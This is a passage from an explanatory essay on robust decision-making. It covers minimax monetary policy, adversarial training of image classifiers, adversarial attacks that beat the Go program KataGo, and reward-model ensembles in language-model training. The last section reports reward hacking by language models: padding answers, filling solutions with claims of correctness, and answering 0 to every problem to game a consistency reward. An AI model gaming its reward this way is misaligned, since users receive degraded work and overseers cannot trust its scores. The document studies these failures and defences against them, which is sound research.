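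A policymaker who averages over the possibilities would also lean towards the stronger response, so the worst-case criterion doesn't explain why the policy is aggressive. Barlevy concludes that both kinds of policymaker respond to asymmetries in the problem. Hedging can mean doing less, more or the same, depending on which error within the set does more harm. None of these is safe in general, so a central bank can't count on its hedge to make it cautious about errors outside the set.

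### Sims's criticism

In 2001 the economist Christopher Sims attacked this research on two grounds. His first objection, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, was that minimax choice violates the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one action to another whichever way an uncertain event turned out should also prefer it before knowing the outcome. People who violate the principle can accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money. Sims saw no reason to recommend such behaviour to a central bank.

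Sims did think minimax calculations were useful for revealing the assumptions behind a policy. In the βu example, the minimax action of 1 is also the best action for someone who believes there is a 75 percent chance that β is 0.5 and a 25 percent chance that it is 1.5. A policymaker can then ask whether that belief is reasonable. If it isn't, Sims would discard the policy.

Hansen and Sargent's work offers an answer to the first objection. Hansen and colleagues connect their robust rules to a theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a person can have consistent preferences without assigning a single probability to every event. The person considers several probability distributions and makes a maxmin choice, taking the option whose worst expected outcome is best. Barlevy adds that many people prefer a lottery with known odds to one with unknown odds, and that nobody can call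 the worst case unlikely without first assigning it a probability. But as Barlevy also notes, the theory shows only that these preferences are coherent and gives no reason why anyone ought to have them, so the dispute on this point seems to come down to taste.

The second objection is harder to answer. Sims accused robust-control economists of giving "careful attention to minor sources of uncertainty, while ignoring major sources". They varied the coefficients of linear models, but those models left out the central bank's difficulty in pushing its interest rate below zero, and with it the danger of a *deflationary spiral*, in which prices keep falling and the bank has lost its means of stopping them. The models also assumed an answer to whether inflation affects output in the long run, which Sims considered unsettled. He feared that the word "robust" would lead policymakers to pay less attention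 to these larger doubts.

The lower limit on interest rates matters most for the rules that respond most strongly. Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent when inflation and output are on target, and output stays there. Taylor's original rule sets the rate to zero once inflation falls 2.7 points below target, while the H-infinity rule does so after a fall of only 0.6 points. If inflation falls further, the rule requires a negative rate, which the bank can't easily set, and the linear analysis behind the rule no longer applies. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008.

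Hansen and Sargent's 2023 approach partly addresses this by treating ambiguity and misspecification separately. A central bank using it could include a model with a lower limit on interest rates alongside a linear one, and allow for errors in both, but someone would still have to think of including the limit.

### Hedging across very different models

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, tested what happens when a central bank's model is wrong in a more basic way. They used three models of the US economy that differ in how people form expectations. People act on forecasts of future policy in the forward-looking model, while only the past matters in the backward-looking one, which is again the Rudebusch–Svensson model. The third model combines the two.

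Levin and Williams designed the best policy for each model and tried it in the other two. They measured its loss as a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate, using various weights. The table shows how far the loss exceeded the best achievable in each model when inflation and the output gap have equal weight and interest-rate changes have half that weight. By the same measure, the US loss in the 1970s was about 125 percent higher than in the 1990s.

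| Rule designed for | Forward-looking economy | Mixed economy | Backward-looking economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 0% | 84% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 144% | 0% | 68% |
| Backward-looking model | 49% | 32% | 0% |
| Lowest average loss over all three | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Lowest worst loss over all three | 27% | 10% | 89% |

The instability comes from how the first rule uses past interest rates. A simplified version sets each quarter's rate partly by multiplying the previous quarter's rate by about 1.5. In a forward-looking economy, people expect the later increases and cut their spending early, so small changes in the rate are enough. In a backward-looking economy, expected increases have no effect, and the bank's response grows until the loop is unstable.

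Levin and Williams report that when Marc Giannoni allowed for errors in the forward-looking model's coefficients, he obtained rules that depended even more on past interest rates than the optimal rule did. The optimal rule was already unstable in the backward-looking economy, and this hedge moved policy further in the wrong direction. Levin and Williams note that Sargent had foreseen this kind of problem in 1999. Changing the shocks in a model tests only a limited range of errors, because the altered shocks still pass through the same equations.

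The last two rows of the table show simple rules that respond to inflation, the output gap and the previous interest rate. The rule with the lowest average loss does fairly well in all three economies. This is possible because a wide range of policies work well enough in the forward-looking economy, so a rule can suit the backward-looking economy, where fewer policies work, with little extra loss in the forward-looking one.

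The minimax rule is less attractive because it is determined mainly by the mixed economy, which is volatile under any policy. Compared with the averaging rule, it lowers the loss there from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises the loss in the backward-looking economy from 12.7 to 21.5. Leonard Savage's alternative, *minimax regret*, measures each loss against the best achievable in the same economy, and it would favour the averaging rule over the minimax rule. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, found that minimax policy sacrificed less performance across four models used at the European Central Bank, though it again depended heavily on one model.

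Levin and Williams then tested the averaging rules in five models that they had not used to design them, including the Federal Reserve Board's own large model. For the same preferences as in the table, the losses were 5, 29, 48, 51 and 52 percent above the best achievable. None of the five economies became unstable. All five models include some forward-looking behaviour, so they may resemble the original three more than the real economy does. Even so, the results are some evidence that hedging across very different models can protect a central bank in economies it did not consider.

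The protection against model error also depended on the bank's goals. For a bank that cared about inflation and steady interest rates but not about output, Levin and Williams found no simple rule that worked well across the original three models, and in one of the five new ones the loss was as much as 200 percent above the best achievable. A bank concerned only with inflation needs to respond strongly to output in the backward-looking model, where policy affects inflation only through output. In the other two original models it should hardly respond to output, because policy can also affect inflation through expectations.

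## Image classifiers and Go programs trained against known attacks

Levin and Williams had only five new economic models in which to test their rules. Machine learning allows a much fuller test. Researchers can take an image classifier trained to resist known attacks and test it on thousands of images altered in ways that its training did not include. They can then run the same test on a classifier without that special training. If the hardened classifier fails, the hardening may have created a new weakness or left an old one in place. If the unhardened classifier does just as badly, the weakness was there before the hardening.

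### Adversarial training

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial training* defends against such examples by creating them during training and teaching the classifier the right answers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write the objective as

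$$\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{r \in S}\ L\big(f(x_i + r),\, y_i\big)$$

where f is the classifier, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ its correct label and r a change to the image. L measures how wrong the answer is. For each image, the inner part picks the most damaging change in the set S, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to reduce the total damage. This is Wald's minimax rule again, and S is the ambiguity set.

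Nobody can find the worst change exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, *projected gradient descent*, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the error fastest and pulls the image back whenever it leaves S.

S is usually a *norm ball*, which contains all changes below a fixed size. Size can be measured in several ways, and the table shows the three balls that Tramèr and Boneh used for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

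| Norm | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any pixel | 0.3 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes to all pixels | 10 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 2 |

These balls cover very different changes. The ℓ∞ ball includes changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, a total change of 235 that is far outside the ℓ1 ball. The ℓ1 ball includes flipping ten pixels from black to white, which is outside the ℓ∞ ball. Norm balls are easy to state and to search, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that they don't fully capture which images look alike to people.

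### Protection against other kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against each of the three kinds of change and another against all three. They attacked each network in several ways and counted how many of 1,000 test images it still classified correctly under the most effective attack.

| Trained against | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ changes | ℓ1 changes | ℓ2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
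| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| All three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

Training against ℓ∞ changes worked well for those changes and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Against the other two kinds, the network did about as badly as one with no defence, so the training had left old weaknesses in place. Protection carried over between ℓ1 and ℓ2, which both allow large changes to a few pixels. Some protection also carried over on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under ℓ1 attack from 0 to 16 percent, and ℓ1 training raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 0 to 53 percent.

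The choice of attack could easily have distorted this comparison. The first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network had learned to respond strongly only to pixel values above certain thresholds, the lowest of which was 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so changing one slightly had almost no effect, and gradient-based attacks had no useful gradient to follow. The network scored 78 percent under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, which makes it look robust. Under an attack that doesn't use gradients, it scored 14 percent and the undefended network scored 31 percent, which makes the hardening look harmful. The two networks scored nearly the same only when Tramèr and Boneh used the most effective attack on each image.

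Training against all three kinds of change at once helped, but it involved a trade-off. The combined network scored 52 percent when the attacker could choose any kind for each image. Without the trade-off it could have reached about 72 percent, the lowest score any specialist got against the kind of change it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, the gap was smaller, with a score of 61 percent against a possible 66.

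Training a network against two kinds of attack separately also didn't fully prepare it for mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes and against small rotations and shifts. It scored 66 percent when the attacker could use only one kind and 56 percent when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On MNIST, allowing combinations reduced the score from 84 to 63 percent. The N-1 rule on Spain's grid similarly didn't cover combinations of failures.

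Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some trade-offs are unavoidable in a simple invented task. Each input has one strong clue to its label and many weak clues that are useful only together. A small ℓ∞ change can reverse all the weak clues, and an ℓ1 change can reverse the strong one. If an attacker reverses the weak clues of an input from class A and the strong clue of an input from class B, both inputs then have a strong clue for A and weak clues for B. No classifier can tell them apart, so any answer is wrong for one of them. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100 percent.

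Networks resist multiple kinds of attack better on real images than on such simple tasks. On MNIST, the network trained against all three kinds was 72 percent accurate under ℓ∞ attack and 63 percent accurate under ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh say that the simple tasks do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

### Noise and fog

Bad weather and poor cameras also damage images, without anyone attacking them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on 15 kinds of such damage, each at five strengths. The table shows accuracy averaged over the strengths.

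| Test images | No defence | Adversarial training | Training with random noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 72% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 77% | 57% | 95% |
| All 15 kinds | 77% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

Adversarial training harmed performance in fog, lowering accuracy by 17 points, about twice as much as on undamaged images. Its effect on contrast is less clear, because accuracy fell by 5 points, less than on undamaged images. But Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 86 to 55 percent. Training with random noise clearly reduced accuracy on contrast, by 25 points compared with only 3 on undamaged images.

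Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Smooth variations across an image have low frequencies, and fine detail has high ones. Noise is relatively strong at high frequencies, so a network that learns to resist it comes to rely more on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes affect most. To check this, they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, and the undefended network made fewer than half as many errors as either hardened network.

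The last column shows that no conservation law like Bode's integral holds here, although this looks like the waterbed effect. AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mix of image transformations chosen to improve ordinary accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations so that tests of those changes would remain unforeseen. The resulting network still beat the undefended one on undamaged images and on all but one of the 15 kinds of damage, but it was more fragile at some individual frequencies.

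Preparing for a specific threat was less reliable. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. The noise evidently differed from fog in other properties that affected accuracy.

### Changes that a classifier should notice

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the ball alters the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false for the balls commonly used on MNIST. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. A classifier that still answers "3" has resisted the change, as it was trained to, but is wrong.

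To produce such images automatically, they took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the ball permitted. They also edited 50 digits by hand for each of two norms. Forty people then labelled the results.

When automatic changes to an image led people to label it differently, the undefended network agreed with their new label 33 percent of the time for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and 51 percent for changes of up to 0.4. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 agreed 0 and 16 percent of the time, respectively. All the hardened networks did worse than the undefended one, so the hardening largely caused this weakness. The samples are small, because at the 0.3 limit the automatic method changed people's answers on only about a fifth of 100 images. But the pattern held at both limits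 and for ℓ0 changes, where the limit is on the number of altered pixels.

One network was proven to classify at least 87 percent of test images correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12 percent of the hand-edited images within that limit. The proof is correct, but in it the right answer is always the original label, even when the edit makes people read a different digit. An oversized set can make a controller conservative, but here it made the classifier give wrong answers.

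The training also did harm beyond the range of changes it protected against. Networks trained against changes of up to a given size have little resistance to larger ones, yet those trained with a limit of 0.2 were worse than the undefended network at noticing meaningful changes of 0.3 or more.

It is hard to define a better set of image changes to train against. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always agrees with human judgement would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. They improved results somewhat by also rotating and shifting the training images, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

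### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

The trade-off seems to have shrunk somewhat, but it hasn't disappeared. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews the main attempts to reduce it, including training against several kinds of attack, new training objectives and larger networks. It describes the gains from all these methods as limited, with new objectives only marginally better than ordinary adversarial training. Larger networks hold up better across attacks of different sizes, but the paper describes both them and ensembles as too resource-intensive for practical use. This assessment may be slightly harsh, since researchers who introduce a new approach have a reason to stress the failings of older ones. Still, researchers in 2026 were trying to make one network robust to different strengths of attack, which is an easier goal than robustness to attacks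 nobody has thought of.

The mismatch with human judgement also appears outside MNIST. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests 21 hardened classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and its title states the conclusion. Four of them are large networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, or about 1.6 percent of the brightness range. That limit is far smaller than those used for MNIST, so lowering the limit doesn't by itself make a classifier's categories match people's.

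Hardening one network can also make others easier to attack. Attackers often build an adversarial example on a network they control, then use it against someone else's. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers and found that examples built on adversarially trained networks worked better against other networks than examples built on ordinary ones. Testing only the hardened network would not reveal this side effect.

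### The discovery of a weakness in KataGo

Go programs should be easier to harden against attack than image classifiers. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. Developers also have a reason to prepare Go programs for hostile opponents, since the game is competitive and image classification is not.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mostly by playing against itself. It picks moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations. *Visits* measure the amount of search, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

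In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. This *adversary* could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took about a tenth of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 percent at ten million visits.

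The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. It gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo's network wrongly evaluates as safe. This *cyclic attack* also worked against several other leading programs, and human experts can use it. KataGo's training had in effect prepared it for opponents that play like KataGo, which rarely, if ever, build these positions.

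### Hardened versions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08 percent of the program's training games to start from cyclic positions, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and two defended programs of their own. The table's last column gives the computing power used to train each adversary as a percentage of the computing power used to train its target.

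| Target | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, unhardened | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Newer cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
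| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |

KataGo learned to resist each attack it had trained against. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December version. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at the same search settings had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the gift adversary's had fallen from 91 percent to zero. But the newer cyclic adversary then won 75 percent of games. Its rings were larger and more oblong than the original adversary's, a difference that hardly matters to a human player. A person could avoid nearly all the losing mistakes, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

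For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training a defender. The final defender beat all eight adversaries it had faced but lost to new ones. It was also weaker in ordinary play. The version of KataGo it started from won 66 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

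The defence made some attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The final cyclic adversary, however, still won 42 percent of games when the defender used 65,536 visits.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo also began releasing larger ones. More recent matches provide little evidence about this weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). According to a Chinese newspaper report (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*), Shin had a two-stone head start in the second game, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. Shin played normal, careful Go, so the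 match didn't test KataGo against the cyclic attack.

The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and chaotic way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This sounds like the known attacks, but a remark on a livestream is weak evidence about any particular version, so it remains uncertain how hard the current KataGo is to exploit.

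### A moved weakness or an old one?

A commenter on the post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested that training against the cyclic attack might only move the vulnerability, "like squeezing a balloon". If so, an adversary that beats a hardened version should fail against earlier versions, which would not yet have the weakness it exploits.

Most of the evidence goes against this. In the nine-round experiment, adversaries that beat one version of the defender also beat the versions before it, and the final adversary beat all of them, even at high search. This suggests that each round closed off some cyclic attacks and left others that had been available from the start. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that network. It beat older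 networks of the same design too. But the oldest of these was from March 2023, three months after the hardening began, so this second comparison is only between lightly and heavily hardened networks.

KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that it builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a *vision transformer*, entirely through self-play. This program had not been hardened and had never trained on cyclic positions, yet an adversary adapted to it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits. The weakness can therefore arise without hardening or convolution. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because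 a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge large rings.

The gift attack is harder to classify. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. According to Tseng and colleagues, either the adversary is highly specialized to the December 2023 network, or the weakness appears only in recent networks. Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, which favours the first explanation. An older network may win a match and still have the weakness, because the adversary may fail to steer the game into a position the network misjudges.

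The most direct test would be to train new adversaries from the same starting point, with the same computing budget, against a network before and after hardening. Tseng and colleagues came close to this with the separately trained adversary, which began from an early version of the original one. When the nine-round defender used 256 visits, this adversary was winning more than 60 percent of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original had learned to exploit the unhardened network. At 4,096 visits, it stalled at 4 percent, whereas the original had reached 97 percent. The hardened program was thus no harder to exploit when it searched little, but much harder when it searched more. But this compares only two training runs, and Tseng and colleagues found such runs unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found its winning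 strategy.

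## Language models trained against several reward models

Tseng and colleagues could always tell when a defence had failed, because the rules of Go determine who has won. There is no such rule for whether a language model has written a good summary, and paying people to grade every answer during training would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict people's judgements, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. To guard against the reward model's mistakes, researchers have trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, which is explicit hedging with the reward models as the ambiguity set.

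### Reward models and over-optimization

To collect data for a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The network gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

fits the recorded choices. A lead of one point, for example, means that people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time.

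Developers can then use the scores in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, often with an algorithm called PPO. With either method, an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model's score is too high. Scores and quality usually rise together at first, but later quality falls while scores keep rising, which is called *over-optimization* or *reward hacking*. Developers usually limit this with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the relative entropy between the trained language model and its original version grows, and so restrains all changes to the model, including improvements.

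Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to measure over-optimization cheaply. The gold model labels the data used to train smaller reward models, then grades the answers those smaller models score highest.

### Two cautious rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared ways of combining k reward models, where Rᵢ(q, a) is the score that model i gives to answer a for prompt q. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score:

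$$R_{\text{WCO}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a).$$

*Uncertainty-weighted optimization* takes the mean score, R̄, and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(q,a) = \bar R(q,a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(q,a)-\bar R(q,a)\big)^2.$$

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Worst-case optimization applies maxmin choice to each answer separately, and it works as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the answer.

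Suppose three reward models score a sound answer 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65. The table shows how they score a rival answer padded with useless text if two of the models have learned to favour length, and if all three have.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Padded, two models favour length | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
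| Padded, all three favour length | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When two models are wrong, the plain mean picks the padded answer, but both cautious rules pick the sound one. When all three are wrong, every rule picks the padded answer by a wide margin. Only the sound answer is penalized for disagreement, because all three models give the padded answer identical scores. This is misspecification, since none of the three models rates the padded answer as poor.

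### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members, built from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. The members differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. The researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree.

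In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model, or 75 percent when labels were flipped. Neither cautious rule showed over-optimization, but the plain mean did with flipped labels.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly hurting performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which did hurt performance. With flipped labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only by about 20 percent under uncertainty-weighted optimization. That method's penalty on disagreement had evidently kept the language model to answers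 on which the members agreed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare *finetune ensembles*, whose members share their pretraining, with more varied *pretrain ensembles*, whose members were pretrained separately.

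The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data, but this did not show how differently they would behave when used to search for the best answer. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

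Variety among the reward models improved the results. In best-of-n summarization with the largest models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3 percent for a finetune ensemble and 90 percent for a pretrain ensemble, when each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores. Using the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

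The remaining failures were errors the members shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the goal was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found these habits using ensembles that averaged their members' scores, so they did not test the lowest-score rule directly. That rule might have helped a little with lists, because only three of the five members led to so many when used alone, but it could hardly have helped where every member strongly rewarded the habit.

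Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles and shared some of their errors. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge instead.

### How many opinions an ensemble holds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what averaging can remove. Suppose the errors of J reward models have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and no model is systematically more generous than another. The variance of the average error, ē, and the expected disagreement, D, are then

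$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}\,\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{(J-1)(1-\rho)}{J}\,\sigma^2.$$

The two add up to σ². So if two ensembles are the same size and their individual models are equally inaccurate, the ensemble whose models disagree *less* has the less accurate average.

Correlation also limits the value of adding members. An ensemble of J models with average correlation ρ is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

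A search makes the remaining error worse. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overrating of the best-scoring of K answers is at most

$$\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)\ln K}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, replacing one reward model with infinitely many lowers this limit by 29 percent. Searching 100 answers instead of 10 raises it back to where it was.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect a shared error. If three reward models each give an answer 0.90, the answer could be worth 0.90, or it could be worth 0.30 with all three scores 0.60 too high.

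Some shared errors come from the preference data and others from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on the Llama family of language models favour systematically different values from those built on the Gemma family, even after training on the same preference data. Combining reward models from different families should therefore remove some shared errors, but it can leave serious ones.

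Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way.

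*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a language model was rewarded for giving the same answer on repeated attempts at a science problem. It learned to answer 0 to every problem, which guaranteed that its answers agreed. In two examples, its working contained the correct result, but it discarded that result and answered 0.

### More pessimism, or a different kind

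The cautious rules turn out to be versions of one formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, in effect apply Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences to reward models. The imaginary opponent shifts weight towards the lower scores, at a price set by β, and the combined score is

$$\tilde R = -\beta\ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-R_i/\beta}\right).$$

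The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula. The approximation is exact if the possible scores follow a normal distribution, but can be very inaccurate otherwise. For scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 and a β of 0.05, the formula gives 0.35 and the approximation gives −0.10, which is lower than any model's score.

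The padded answer has three scores of 0.90, so the formula gives 0.90 whatever β is. The opponent can only move weight between scores that some member gave, so no amount of pessimism can lower the result. Economists' rules based on relative entropy have the same limitation.

A method by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, can reach further. It retrains a single reward model, r, by solving

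$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + w\,L(r).$$

V_r(π) is the average score that r gives to the answers of language model π, and π_ref is a reference language model. L measures how badly r predicts people's recorded preferences, and w is the weight on L. The reward model must therefore score the answers that the search selects as low as possible while still fitting the human data.

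In effect, the ambiguity set contains every reward model that fits those data well, including ones that ordinary training would never produce. If the data are equally consistent with rewarding length and with ignoring it, this method should pick a model that ignores it, even if five ordinary reward models would all have favoured long answers. But if the annotators themselves preferred padded answers, the data support a preference for padding, and pessimism won't remove it. On a summarization task, the method raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove compares the result only with language models whose answers the preference data cover.

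Pessimism can also discard useful information. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) allow the true scores for each prompt to differ from the reward model's by a total of up to δ. If the reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and δ is 2, a language model that maximizes its worst-case score gives each answer half the time, regardless of which one scored higher. One that minimizes its worst-case regret, Savage's alternative, gives the higher-scoring answer 75 percent of the time.

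They tested both rules on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows the largest improvement each method reached during training, as measured by a separate reward model. GRPO is a newer variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 |
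| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 |
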